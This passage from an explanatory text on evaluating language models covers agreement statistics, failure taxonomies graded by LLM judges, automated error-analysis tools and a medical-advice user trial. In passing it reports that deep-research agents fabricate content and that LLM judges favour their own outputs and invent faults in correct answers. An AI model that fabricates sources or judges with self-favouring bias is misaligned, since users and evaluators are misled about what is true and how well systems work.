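Crabtree's defence of small samples draws on the sociologist Harvey Sacks, who argued that a society's arrangements must be visible in small samples because anyone who grows up in it meets only a small part of it but learns to deal with almost everyone else. Sacks's example was a linguist who wrote a decent grammar of a Native American language from conversations with one speaker. In the same way, an interview with one moderator might reveal a rule that the whole team follows, but it could not show what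 share of classifier A's flags are wrong, because the errors may not be spread evenly through its output.

Crabtree replied to several researchers' published commentaries in *Author's response to commentaries on H is for Human* (2026). Jeffrey Bardzell, who has published dozens of qualitative papers in the field, doubted that anyone was suppressing such work. Bonnie Nardi thought that if findings were self-evident, there would be no disagreements in the literature. Peter Pirolli objected that science advances through strenuous doubt. Crabtree had originally advised reviewers not to try to think of ways to doubt a result. In his milder reply, he asks them to have a reason before doubting and accepts that they may reject a study whose data do not visibly support its claims. He adds that a great many qualitative studies fail this test.

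### Why the thresholds for kappa are conventions

Researchers who measure agreement still have to decide how much is enough. On Landis and Koch's scale, a kappa from 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the alpha coefficient, says it is customary to require at least 0.800, and he accepts nothing below 0.667 even for tentative conclusions. A coefficient of 0.65 would therefore count as substantial on Landis and Koch's scale but fall short of Krippendorff's minimum. According to McDonald and colleagues, researchers have adopted such cut-offs without strong empirical evidence. One paper in their sample defended a kappa of 0.54 on the grounds that its codebook left room for subjectivity.

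No single cut-off could work everywhere, because kappa depends on how common a category is. The two coders who sorted 100 posts into sarcastic and not sarcastic disagreed on 20 of them, 10 in each direction, and had a kappa of 0.52. The same 20 disagreements give other values if the category is more or less common:

| Posts each coder marks "yes" | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
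| 50 | 80% | 50% | 0.60 |
| 30 | 80% | 58% | 0.52 |
| 15 | 80% | 74.5% | 0.22 |

The coders make the same number of conflicting decisions each time, but Landis and Koch would call the first result "moderate" and the last "fair". Kappa also leaves out the direction of the disagreements. In all three rows the disagreements cancel out, so both coders say yes at the same rate. If one coder had said yes to all 20 disputed posts, their rates would differ by 20 percentage points. McDonald and colleagues suggest that researchers choose and justify a target before they start coding, which at least prevents them from later picking the scale that makes their result look best.

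### A failure category put to the test

*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, November 2026) shows how much can go wrong in turning a failure taxonomy into a published rate. Beesetty had twelve language models solve 22 school-level maths problems, drawn from only eight templates, in eleven languages. Removing technical failures left 2,316 graded records, of which 1,546 were wrong answers.

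Claude Sonnet 5 acted as LLM judge. It received the question, the reference answer and the model's output, and looked for quotable evidence of three kinds of failure:

- **Compositional collapse:** the model notices a necessary part of the problem, then drops or misuses it.
- **Reasoning drift:** the early steps are correct, but a later error carries through to the answer.
- **Format instability:** the output breaks a required format, which only some problems had.

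A program then gave each failure one label by testing for the categories in a fixed order, starting with collapse. If it found no evidence for any of them, it put the failure in a remainder category. Collapse was the most common label for all twelve models, which looked like an important discovery about how language models reason.

### When categories overlap

The judge found evidence for more than one category in 775 failures (50.1%). Almost all of these combined collapse and drift, which the definitions make likely. A response that mentions a price change halfway through a problem and leaves it out of later steps counts as collapse, but it also counts as drift because it starts correctly and goes wrong later.

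When Beesetty tested for drift first, drift became the most common label for eleven of the twelve models. Depending on the order of the tests, collapse accounted for between 26.4% and 76.4% of failures. This 50-point range matches the size of the overlap, because the program assigns each failure with evidence for two categories to whichever one it tests first.

The same thing could happen with classifier A. Of its 50 wrongful flags, 30 fall on posts that quote abuse to condemn it. Suppose 28 of the 50 posts are sarcastic, including 18 of the 30 that quote abuse. If the codebook assigns posts that fit both categories to quotation, quotation accounts for 60% of the errors and sarcasm for 20%. If it assigns them to sarcasm, quotation accounts for 24% and sarcasm for 56%. Each table would be correct under its codebook, but developers would work on different problems depending on which one they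 used.

The company could avoid this by reporting each category separately and letting the shares add up to more than 100%. Beesetty reports collapse this way, and the judge found evidence of it in 50.0% to 90.2% of failures, depending on the model. The order of the tests no longer affects those shares, but any mistakes the judge makes in recognising collapse still do.

### Agreement on the answer but not on the reason

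To check this, Beesetty recruited a native speaker of each language. Between them they read 179 transcripts and said whether the final answer was correct. If it was wrong, they also said whether the model had noticed a key detail and then dropped or misused it. They had a short definition and an example, but did not know the category's name or the judge's verdict. Two other language models graded the same transcripts with the judge's instructions:

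| Rater compared with the judge | Kappa for correctness | Kappa for collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 0.932 | 0.093 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.917 | 0.348 |
| Qwen2.5-32b | 0.854 | 0.049 |

Everyone could tell a right answer from a wrong one, but the native speakers and the judge often disagreed about collapse. On the 142 transcripts that the native speakers marked wrong, the two agreed about collapse only 50.7% of the time, when chance alone would give 45.7%. The judge saw collapse in 94 of these transcripts and the native speakers in 52. McDonald and colleagues suggest that yes-or-no coding probably needs only one coder. That may be true of correctness, but collapse was also a yes-or-no question, and the judge and the native speakers answered it very differently.

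A kappa of 0.093 could mean that the category is too vague for anyone to apply, or that this judge applies it strangely. Beesetty asked a second native speaker of each language to rate the same 142 transcripts. The second group marked 21 as unclear. On the other 121, the two groups of speakers agreed 83.5% of the time, for a kappa of 0.659, while neither group's kappa with the judge was above 0.094. The two groups' disagreements nearly cancelled out, so they found collapse at almost the same rate (40.5% and 42.1%). If the unclear cases all count as collapse, the kappa between the two groups drops to 0.467.

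Beesetty then gave Claude Sonnet 5 the instructions the people had received. On the 106 transcripts where everyone gave a clear answer, its kappa with the second group rose from 0.147 to 0.636, almost as high as the agreement between people. Its kappa with its own earlier labels was only 0.197. The wording of the task had affected the labels more than whether a person or a model assigned them.

The two sets of instructions differed in four ways, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. The original definition included details that the model had "invented" as well as those it had noticed. It told the judge to search every transcript for every kind of failure, which may have encouraged it to find something. It contained no example, and it told the judge to rely on the reference answer.

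Beesetty interprets the higher agreement cautiously because both groups of people and the reinstructed judge had the same definition and the same example, a clear case in which a model calculates a quantity and then leaves it out. They may have agreed because the example led them all to a narrow reading of the category. The result shows that people can apply these instructions consistently, but no coefficient can settle whether the instructions capture everything worth calling collapse, which is a question of interpretation.

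### The missing spots

The judge found collapse 1.81 times as often as the first group of native speakers did. Beesetty split this figure by language and by set of problems, and found that two problems about puppies accounted for much of the excess. The judge found collapse 4.18 times as often as the people did on those two problems, and 1.17 times as often on all the others.

The problem was to find what percentage of a group of 900 puppies had spots. In the English version, each of Ibrahim's dogs has "13 puppies with spots", which makes 702 spotted puppies. Another 99 bring the total to 801, so the reference answer is 89%. The Bengali and Chinese translations left out the words "with spots", so only the 99 count as spotted and the correct answer to the translated question is 11%. All twelve models scored zero in both languages, although many of them had correctly answered the translated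 question.

The judge compared the models' answers with the reference and concluded that the models had dropped an important detail. It labelled 27 of the 32 Bengali and Chinese transcripts as collapse, while the two groups of people labelled 4 and 8. One native speaker explained in a note that the model had counted the 702 puppies as unspotted because the question did not mention their spots.

Beesetty had already automatically compared the numbers in all the translations. This check found other faults, such as a Chinese problem in which eight vacant flats per building had become a whole building of vacant flats. The check could not detect the missing spots because every number was still there.

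The case bears on the dispute between Crabtree and Pirolli. The judge quoted the transcripts to support its labels, and this would probably have convinced a reader who knew only the English question. A ratio of four to one is the kind of reason for doubt that Crabtree asks for, but nobody would have known about it without independent raters.

However, the faulty translations do not explain the low agreement. Without the problem set that contained them, the judge and the native speakers found collapse at similar rates, 56.5% and 48.2%, but kappa was still only 0.180. Two coders can therefore report similar totals while often disagreeing about which transcripts show collapse.

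### Four checks before comparing failure rates

Beesetty recommends four checks for anyone who wants to compare how often different models fail in a particular way:

1. **Change the order of the tests.** If a program or codebook assigns one label per failure, apply the rules in a different order. If the most common category changes, report the share of failures that show evidence of each category instead. This takes one more pass over existing labels.
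2. **Report the overlap.** State how many failures fit more than one category. In Beesetty's study, the share ranged from 10.9% to 72.3% depending on the model, so forcing each failure into one category distorted some models' results much more than others'.
3. **Have people rate a sample that includes the hard cases.** Beesetty's first six languages to come back were ones in which the models did well. They showed almost no gap between the judge and the native speakers, and the gap appeared only when the other languages arrived. A second person should rate the same items, since otherwise nobody can tell a vague category from a bad judge.
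4. **Trace a one-sided disagreement to its items.** If one rater finds a failure much more often than another, find out which items are responsible and read them before describing the gap as a bias.

The first two take almost no effort. The third takes much more work, though 142 transcripts and two people per language were enough to overturn the study's original conclusion.

We do not know how often other taxonomies would fail these checks. Beesetty tested only one category, of their own definition, on school maths with one judge. Each language had one reader per round, so a strict reader and a difficult language would look the same in the results. Beesetty was also the first reader for Telugu. The study did not test whether a better judge would change the ranking of the twelve models. Cemri and colleagues' taxonomy of multi-agent failures has passed part of the third check, with a kappa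 of 0.88 between its human annotators.

### Matching the standard to the claim

The two views of agreement conflict less once researchers say what kind of claim they are making. Four claims about classifier A would need different support:

| Claim | Support it needs |
|---|---|
| A sometimes accuses people of threats they did not make | One post with A's explanation, which anyone can check |
| Of A's wrongful flags, 60% fall on posts that quote abuse | A random sample, a codebook, independent coders and a report of their agreement |
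| A makes this mistake more often than B | The same, with coders who do not know which classifier flagged each post |
| Moderators take the classifier's confidence as criticism of their own judgement | Quotations, an account of how the interviews went and a discussion of moderators who felt otherwise |

Comparisons are especially sensitive to coding errors. Suppose quotation posts make up 60% of A's wrongful flags and 30% of B's. If the coders recognise 80% of such posts and wrongly include 10% of the others, they will report 52% for A and 31% for B. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 21 even though the coders' error rates are the same for both classifiers. If a lenient coder handles A's posts and a strict one handles B's, they could create a gap where none exists.

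Someone who reports a new kind of failure does not need a kappa, because a single case proves that the failure can happen. But readers must be able to trace the case, so they need the input, the full output, the reference label and the analyst's reasons for calling it a failure. In Beesetty's study, a Bengali speaker with this information could have seen that the model was right and the question was wrong.

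An analyst who interprets what people say must be just as open about how they reached a finding, but a second analyst may reasonably see something else in the same interviews. If the company then claims that most moderators feel criticised, the standard changes because the claim is about a rate. It requires a rule for what counts as feeling criticised and a check that someone else can apply the rule.

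In the *Explain the Flag* study, free-text comments revealed that a system's explanations sometimes exaggerated how toxic a post was. One good example would be enough to show that the problem exists. But to find out whether a new version exaggerates less, the developers would have to define exaggeration, and at least two people would have to apply the definition to explanations from both versions without knowing which was which. Because this takes many hours of reading, researchers have begun to build tools that use language models to construct and apply taxonomies automatically.

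## Can language models do the qualitative analysis?

Language models can write a plausible diagnosis of almost any faulty output, and several tools turn thousands of these diagnoses into a table of failure categories. The tables cover far more outputs than a team could read, but evidence that they are accurate is limited. In the most direct comparison with human analysts, the best models' diagnoses matched a person's in about two thirds of cases, and their failure categories matched the human ones poorly.

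### From one faulty output to a table

Most of the tools follow the same four steps, which mirror the manual procedure. An LLM judge reads each faulty output and writes a short diagnosis. A model merges similar diagnoses into categories, then assigns every case to a category. A program counts the cases in each.

An example from Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, shows how this works. A medical benchmark includes the question "what does tasmar contain". Tasmar is a drug for Parkinson's disease, and the reference answer lists its active ingredient, tolcapone, and 13 inactive ones, such as talc. GPT-4o named tolcapone, then described what the drug does and its risk to the liver. The answer scored too low to pass, so it entered the pipeline:

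1. The judge lists what a correct answer needs and checks the output against each point. GPT-4o's answer names the active ingredient but leaves out the inactive ones, so the judge labels the failure "Omission of Required Ingredient List".
2. A model receives batches of these labels, without the outputs themselves, and groups them into categories. One category, "Missing Required Element", covers answers that leave out mandatory content.
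3. The model assigns the Tasmar label to that category.
4. The program finds that the category holds 15.56% of all the sampled failures, more than any other.

In the final table, the Tasmar answer is one of about 1,100 cases under the same heading. Another is a maths answer that found all three solutions to an equation but gave only one in its last line. Someone who just wanted to know which drug is in the tablet might have been happy with GPT-4o's answer about Tasmar. The judge used the reference as its standard, but the table doesn't show this.

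### How the tools differ

In *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge*, Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues (2025) have a model build categories one case at a time. The model compares each new diagnosis with the existing categories, then either adds the case to one of them or creates a new one. A workshop version with the same title (Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues, 2026) adds a test of whether the reports help developers.

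*CLEAR* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that can work without reference answers. It allows a case to belong to several categories, and developers can click on a category in a dashboard to read the outputs behind it. ErrorMap, the method in the Tasmar example, gives the judge the reference answer and up to three correct answers from other models. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues ran it on about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets to produce ErrorAtlas, a fixed taxonomy of 17 categories.

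*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that generates new test questions. It alternates between exploring new topics and varying questions that the tested model has already got wrong, and it uses web search and Python code to help establish the reference answers. Software then groups failures with similar questions and error descriptions, and a language model describes each group. That model is given typical failures and also borderline ones, each paired with a similar question that the tested model answered correctly, so it can describe where a weakness ends. Because the program searches for failures, its counts don't measure how common they are in ordinary use.

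People did the most work in Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* These agents search the web and write long reports. The team drew on about 1,000 reports and followed the three stages of coding used in grounded theory:

- In open coding, five language models from different companies wrote codes for the failures. After merging similar codes and discarding rare ones, the team had 51.
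- Axial coding examines how codes relate to each other, for example as cause and effect, and joins them into broader categories. After each of three rounds, three experts independently annotated a sample of 24 or 54 records and spent about five hours settling disagreements and refining definitions. This produced 14 categories.
- Selective coding links the categories under a few core ones, in this case reasoning, retrieval and generation.

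The five teams checked different things:

| Tool or taxonomy | Is the diagnosis of a case right? | Do the categories match a person's? | Did it improve a system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge | Matched a person's in about two thirds of cases | Weak match on real data | Scores rose on three tasks |
| CLEAR | No comparison with human labels | No comparison | 12 people rated the tool |
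| ErrorMap | Another model accepted 91% | Totals resembled one manual analysis | Not tested |
| ProbeLLM | People confirmed the right-or-wrong verdicts | People found the groups coherent | Training on the failures helped |
| Deep research taxonomy | Experts and a model agreed on three broad categories | Experts revised the categories | Not tested |

### Whether the diagnoses are right

Chirkova and colleagues diagnosed 297 faulty outputs from 12 datasets and compared their diagnoses with those of several models. The best model, Qwen-2.5-32B, matched their diagnosis in 68.7% of cases, GPT-4o in 66.3%, and the smallest Qwen model in 30.7%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged whether the diagnoses matched. In a check on 50 cases, strong commercial models agreed with a person's judgment 85–90% of the time.

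The test was easier than real error analysis because the researchers left out cases with several faults and cases where the reference seemed wrong. The second exclusion could matter a lot, given how many bad references Li and colleagues found. But some mismatches between the human and GPT-4o diagnoses were not mistakes. In one case, the human diagnosis said the output had hit its length limit, while GPT-4o said the answer was incomplete. Both are true, but a developer can act on the first more easily.

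Other diagnoses were wrong. One model gave Cristiano Ronaldo's name in English when the reference had it in Russian. GPT-4o attributed the failure to extra information in the answer, but that could not have prevented a match, because the metric only checked whether the reference appeared somewhere in the answer.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues had a second model check ErrorMap's diagnoses, and it accepted 91.1% of them. This is weaker evidence than a comparison with people, because a model may accept any diagnosis that sounds reasonable. When the researchers reworded the judge's instructions and compared 100 pairs of labels by hand, they found that 25 pairs referred to different errors. Both labels in a pair may be true, since an output can contain more than one error. But ErrorMap is supposed to identify the first major error, which should not change when the instructions are reworded.

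The wording of the instructions also had a large effect on CLEAR's results. When GPT-4o judged Mixtral 8x7B's answers to technical questions, it found no issues in 51.9% of them with general instructions and 18.5% with instructions tailored to the task. Yehudai and colleagues had no human labels to show which figure was more accurate.

ProbeLLM's five annotators agreed with every right-or-wrong verdict they checked. Judging whether an answer is right is the easier part of the analysis, as Beesetty also found. The annotators accepted the reference answers for about 94% of the generated questions. Questions with wrong reference answers tend to be counted as failures, so they make up a larger share of the failures than of the whole set. If 6 of 100 questions have wrong references and a model fails 36 of the 100, up to a sixth of its failures could be false.

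Most of these judges are now much weaker than the best models, and the gap between small and large Qwen models suggests that stronger judges would do better. But capability is not the only limit, since Beesetty's much newer judge also needed clearer instructions.

### Whether the categories match

Chirkova and colleagues compared groupings using the adjusted Rand index, which measures how often two groupings agree on whether a pair of cases belongs together, corrected for chance. A score of 1 means the groupings are identical, and 0 is the score expected by chance. With GPT-4o, their method scored 0.73 on artificial data, where the diagnoses were reworded versions of known issues, and 0.14 on the real outputs. Two people would not group the cases identically either, and about a third of the diagnoses were wrong before the grouping began, but 0.14 is still close to chance.

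The reports can still look alike. These are the categories for a task in which a model had to rewrite toxic sentences politely:

| Human analyst | Cases | GPT-4o | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence not detoxified | 7 | Inadequate Toxicity Mitigation | 12 |
| English instead of Russian | 6 | Language Preservation Failure | 6 |
| Refusal to answer | 6 | Inconsistent Task Refusal | 2 |
| Changed meaning | 5 | Contextual Meaning Alteration | 5 |
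| Extra comment | 4 | Extraneous Commentary Inclusion | 4 |
| Part of sentence omitted | 3 | Tone Modification Through Omission | 1 |
| Reply instead of a rewrite | 2 | Non-Toxicity Commentary Deviation | 1 |

Chirkova and colleagues conclude that the model-written reports resemble human ones. The lists of problems are similar, but the priorities differ. Refusals tie for second place in the human report, yet a developer who read only GPT-4o's report would probably leave them until later.

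Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compared ErrorMap's results on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of knowledge and reasoning, with the benchmark creators' manual analysis of GPT-4o's errors and found a similar distribution. But similar totals can hide disagreement about individual cases, as they did in Beesetty's study. In another test, a model given the category ErrorMap had assigned to a failure and a random alternative chose the assigned one 92% of the time, but a random alternative is often easy to rule out.

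ErrorMap also rebuilt its taxonomy under different conditions. A version built with reworded instructions and a larger sample covered 88% of the original categories, and one built with a smaller model and half the original sample covered 52%.

For ProbeLLM, annotators saw four failures from one group and one from another, and picked the odd one out 93% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. They also rated the written descriptions between 4.3 and 4.5 out of 5 for faithfulness, specificity and usefulness. The groups are therefore coherent, although people starting from scratch might have drawn them differently. The software left 32% to 51% of failures ungrouped across the five models for which Huang and colleagues report the figure, and the descriptions don't cover those failures.

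For the deep research taxonomy, four experts and Gemini 2.5 Flash coded reports by two agents. Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.82 for one agent and 0.85 for the other, above the customary threshold of 0.80. These figures cover only the three core categories, so coders who agree that a report has a retrieval failure may still disagree about which of the five retrieval categories the failure belongs to.

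"Strategic Content Fabrication" is the most common of the 14 categories, with 19% of failures. An expert can check whether a cited source exists, but the word "strategic" implies a purpose that nobody can determine from the report. Van Miltenburg and colleagues advise against this kind of name.

### Whether anyone used the results to improve a system

Chirkova and colleagues built simple setups for three tasks, then revised each one twice using only the reports from their tool. Scores rose from 4% to 62% for Llama-3.1-8B on questions about dates, from 0% to 86% for Qwen-2.5-7B on sorting words, and from 78% to 80% for GPT-4.1 on recommending films.

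Much of the improvement on dates came from fixing the test. The largest category in the first report was 29 correct answers that the scoring program had rejected. For example, the model had written "(A) 10/15/1924" where the reference answer was just "(A)". The researchers told the model to end with only the letter, and the score rose to 30%. It reached 62% after they also told the model to begin by working out which day counted as "today" and to end with the date and the chosen option. On the sorting task, the main problem was incomplete lists, so the researchers raised the limit on output length.

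These are real repairs, and the tool correctly separated faults in the test from faults in the model. But a developer who read ten outputs would probably have noticed the same problems. The study had no comparison group of developers who spent the same time reading outputs, so it cannot show that the reports are better than reading. The gain was smallest on films, where the original setup already worked.

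Huang and colleagues trained two models on failures that ProbeLLM had found. Both models improved on the kinds of questions they had tended to get wrong, and their performance on ordinary benchmark questions held steady. The gains grew up to about 150–200 training examples. The training rewarded correct answers and did not use the descriptions of failure modes, so the results support automated searching for failures but not the qualitative analysis of them.

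Twelve practitioners tried CLEAR on datasets that the researchers chose. They gave it an average of 4.25 out of 5 for saving time and 3.83 for trustworthiness. Some found the categories vague or could not tell which errors mattered most. These ratings show that people would like such a tool, but not whether it improved their systems.

### Failures that the judge shares with the model

Language models learn from similar texts, so a model used as a judge may make the same mistake as the model it is judging. Yehudai and colleagues acknowledge that judges can overlook subtle errors and favour their own outputs. The risk is greatest when the judge has no reference answers. If the social media company's judge treats any post containing a slur as hateful, as classifier A may do, it will approve all 30 flags on posts that quote abuse, and the table will omit that category.

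The usual response is to give the judge outside information. ErrorMap supplies references and other models' correct answers, ProbeLLM uses code and web searches, and the deep research study used five models in the hope that their blind spots would differ. Reference labels would at least give the company's judge 30 mismatches to explain.

But a judge that relies on references will repeat any mistakes in them, as Beesetty's did with mistranslated questions. Several models can also share a misconception common in their training data. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues call their own approach somewhat circular, but argue that checking an answer is generally easier than producing one. They accept that this may not always hold.

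Judges also make the opposite mistake, and Chirkova and colleagues found that models tended to invent faults in fully correct outputs. When asked for every fault in an output, GPT-4o tended to list three, whatever the output. Chirkova and colleagues therefore give their tool only low-scoring outputs and ask for one fault in each. This reduces false alarms, but the tool never examines correct answers reached by bad reasoning, such as the lucky guesses that Rechtorík and colleagues found.

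### Categories that are too general

ErrorMap instructs the model to prefer names like "Factual Error" to "Incorrect Anatomical Knowledge" so that the categories work across subjects. This favors headings like "Missing Required Element", which could apply to almost any task, whereas a hospital choosing a model would want to know that the errors were about anatomy. ErrorMap also forbids vague categories such as "Other" and allows the model to ignore ambiguous cases, so the taxonomy can look tidier than the failures are.

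General category names are useful for comparing many models, which is the purpose of ErrorAtlas. ErrorMap can also divide its categories further. For instance, "Missing Required Element" has a subcategory for missing contextual details, which in turn has one for missing background.

Models can produce specific categories too. One of ProbeLLM's failure modes concerns database designs that store an author's name in both the books table and a separate authors table, so changing one leaves the other out of date. A developer could turn this into a test straight away. The description also includes a guess about the cause, which is that the model copies familiar templates without checking the rules.

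CLEAR produced some categories that were too broad to help much and others that were too specific. With one grouping method, its largest category for the technical questions was "Lacks completeness and omits crucial details", which covered 59.6% of answers. With an older method, one category for maths problems was "The calculation in step 7 is incorrect". The right level of detail depends on what the developers can change, and the model lacks that information unless someone provides it.

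### Criteria drift

In 2024, Shreya Shankar and colleagues found that people evaluating a model's outputs often discover new criteria for what counts as a failure, and revise old ones, as they read. They named this "criteria drift". Their tool, EvalGen, suggested criteria based on the user's own analysis of outputs.

Suppose the company's moderators at first treat all of A's wrongful flags as equally bad. After reading the 30 posts that quote abuse, they realise that many of the writers were reporting attacks on themselves. They may then decide that removing these posts is much worse than removing an insult between friends. Pregnancy Justice's staff similarly found that they wanted their false positives. If a pipeline delivers a finished table, nobody changes their mind by reading the examples, so the original criteria stay in place. A stronger judge would apply those criteria more accurately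 but wouldn't improve them.

Interactive tools are meant to keep people involved. *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) presents Attune, which scores texts instead of sorting failures but faces the same problem. In the paper's example, GPT-4.1 rated injuries from 1 to 4 and gave the top score both to a child with no pulse and to a child with a pulse who was making eye contact. Clinicians had scored the second child 2.

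Attune compares records in pairs, assigns scores that fit the comparisons, and derives its criteria and rules from the results. A clinician can edit the criteria and rules or drag a patient to a different score, and Attune applies the correction when it rescores the records. Attune adds the clinician's own scores to a validation set, so it can show whether its scores are getting closer to the clinician's.

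Chopra and colleagues report that, on three datasets, Attune was more accurate than giving a model ordinary instructions. They also tested it with eight experts in healthcare, law, education and AI evaluation, who quickly came to trust the criteria it derived. That trust could be a weakness as well as a strength, because a ready-made list may discourage people from forming their own view. If a clinician builds the validation set mostly by scoring patients whose ratings look wrong, accuracy on that set will also be a poor estimate of accuracy on the other patients.

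### A division of labour

A reasonable arrangement leaves the criteria to people and most of the labelling to a model. The company could analyse 2,000 overturned flags like this:

1. Two moderators read a random sample and write their own notes before they see any categories from a model.
2. A model looks for failures in the remaining posts that the notes don't cover. The moderators decide which of its suggestions to keep, and write the codebook.
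3. The model labels all 2,000 posts, answering yes or no for each category and quoting the words that support its answer.
4. The moderators label a random sample of the posts that the model put in each category, and another of those it left out, without seeing its labels.

The fourth step is the audit, and it allows the company to correct the model's counts. Suppose the model puts 900 of the 2,000 posts in the category for quoting abuse to condemn it. The moderators read 100 of the 900 and agree about 70. They also read 100 of the other 1,100 and find 10 that the model missed. The corrected estimate is:

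0.70 × 900 + 0.10 × 1,100 = 740

Quotation therefore accounts for about 37% of the overturned flags, not 45%. Without the model, the moderators would have had to read roughly 300 random posts to estimate this as precisely, so the model saved them about a third of the reading. The saving grows quickly as the model improves. If the moderators had agreed with the model on 95 of the first 100 posts and found only 2 cases of quotation in the second 100, matching the precision of those 200 readings would have taken more than 900 random ones.

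The company should repeat the audit whenever it changes the judge, its instructions or the codebook, since rewording alone can change the results. To compare classifiers, it needs a separate audit for each, because the judge may make more mistakes on one classifier's posts than on another's. The moderators should also read some posts whose flags nobody has overturned, because the 2,000 posts don't include wrongful flags that users never appealed.

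## What do users and expert reviewers find that a score does not?

Analysts who code a model's outputs, with or without another model's help, can find only faults in the text. A correct reply can still fail because the user misunderstands it, distrusts it or left something important out of the question.

Suppose classifier A's flags go to moderators, who make the final decision. A still flags 150 of the 200 hateful posts, along with 50 harmless ones. The moderators rightly dismiss 40 of the 50 wrongful flags, but they also dismiss 40 of the 150 correct ones. The company now removes 110 hateful posts and 10 harmless ones, which gives a precision of 0.92, a recall of 0.55 and an F1 of 0.69, while A's F1 is still 0.75. Reading A's errors would not reveal the 40 hateful posts that the moderators wrongly dismissed, because A classified them correctly. The company would have to compare the moderators'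 decisions with A's, then watch or question the moderators to learn why they overruled A.

### A trial of medical advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of loss in a randomised trial that tested whether language models help ordinary people decide what to do about symptoms.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions such as gallstones, pneumonia and subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. They revised each scenario until they agreed which of five courses of action, ranging from self-care to calling an ambulance, was best. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each case, and their combined lists became the reference. The scenarios included irrelevant details about the patient's life, so participants had to work out what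 mattered.

The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service (NHS) site. Each participant answered up to two scenarios, giving 600 responses per group. For each scenario, they chose a course of action and named the medical conditions behind their choice.

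The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, and searched the participants' conversations for any relevant condition that a model had mentioned:

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned a relevant condition when talking to a participant | Chose the best course of action when given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
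| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The models on their own named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. Participants who used them did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the best course of action in fewer than 44.2%.

People with a language model chose the best course of action about as often as the control group, but they did significantly worse at naming a relevant medical condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. If 34% of the models' users named one, about 48% of the control group would have done so. The article's abstract understates this difference by describing the models' users as "no better than the control group" on both questions.

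The conversations show that the right answer was lost at two points. The models suggested a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the full scenario, but only about 69% of the time when a participant described the symptoms. Participants then left the relevant condition out of their final answers in at least half of the cases where a model had suggested one. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did little better than picking at random from the models' suggestions.

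### Reading 30 conversations

To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, choosing one at random for each combination of model and scenario. For each conversation, they recorded:

1. whether the participant's first message contained enough information to identify the condition;
2. whether the participant had supplied enough by the end;
3. how accurate the model's suggestions were;
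4. whether the participant followed the model's recommendation.

In 16 of the 30 conversations, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. One participant with the gallstones scenario did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which could have pointed to gallstones. Participants mentioned more symptoms later in 7 of the 16 conversations, either unprompted or because the model asked, but the missing details never came up in the other 9. Bean and colleagues compare this with a medical consultation, in which the doctor asks questions because patients may not know which symptoms are important.

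Some of the models' replies were misleading. In two conversations, the model made a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones when the participant gave more detail. In two others, the model focused on a minor term in the participant's message, "pre-eclampsia" in one case and "Saudi Arabia" in the other. One model recommended part of a US phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number, which was correct for Australia but wrong for the participant, who was in the UK.

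The participants' habits mattered too. Several mainly asked closed questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress, which left the model little room to suggest anything else. Two seemed to treat the model as a person when they justified their decisions, and one of them said it had seemed "pretty confident". Another participant withheld some information and later used it to test the model's suggestions. Some conversations still succeeded. In one about renal colic, the pain caused by kidney stones, Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms at first, but the participant steered it to the correct conclusion.

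In the most alarming example, two people asked GPT-4o about the subarachnoid haemorrhage. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues call this inconsistent because the messages were so similar. However, only the person who got the right advice said the headache came on suddenly, which is a classic warning sign of a bleed. The bad advice may therefore be partly due to another incomplete message, although the other symptoms were reason enough to seek urgent care. Researchers could test this by adding the missing detail to the first person's message and running the model several times with and without it, much as Wu and colleagues edited passages to test what had distracted BiDAF.

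The trial's percentages alone would fit several explanations, including that the models knew too little medicine. A developer who read the conversations would be more likely to work on getting the model to ask about missing symptoms than on more medical training, which would do little if the user has not said where the pain is.

### What 30 conversations cannot show

The 30 sampled conversations are fewer than 2% of the 1,800 that participants had with the models. In the sample, 53% of first messages were incomplete, with a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 70%. With ten conversations per model and three per scenario, the sample is also too small to show whether one model coped better with incomplete messages than another. It had only one conversation for each model and scenario, so at least one of the two headache conversations must have come from outside it. Nobody can therefore use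 the sample to estimate how common such contradictions are.

Bean and colleagues do not report whether people with incomplete first messages ended up with wrong answers more often than people with complete ones, so incomplete messages are a likely but unproven cause of the failures. The models' 94.9% success with the full scenarios supports this explanation, but in that test the models were also asked directly to name the relevant conditions, while participants asked whatever they liked.

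The article gives no measure of agreement for the coding, although deciding whether a message contains "enough" information takes medical judgement and two doctors might well disagree about a borderline case. The transcripts also do not show why participants left a correct suggestion out of their final answer. They may have overlooked it, disbelieved it or considered it too unlikely to list. A think-aloud session or an interview straight afterwards could have distinguished these reasons.

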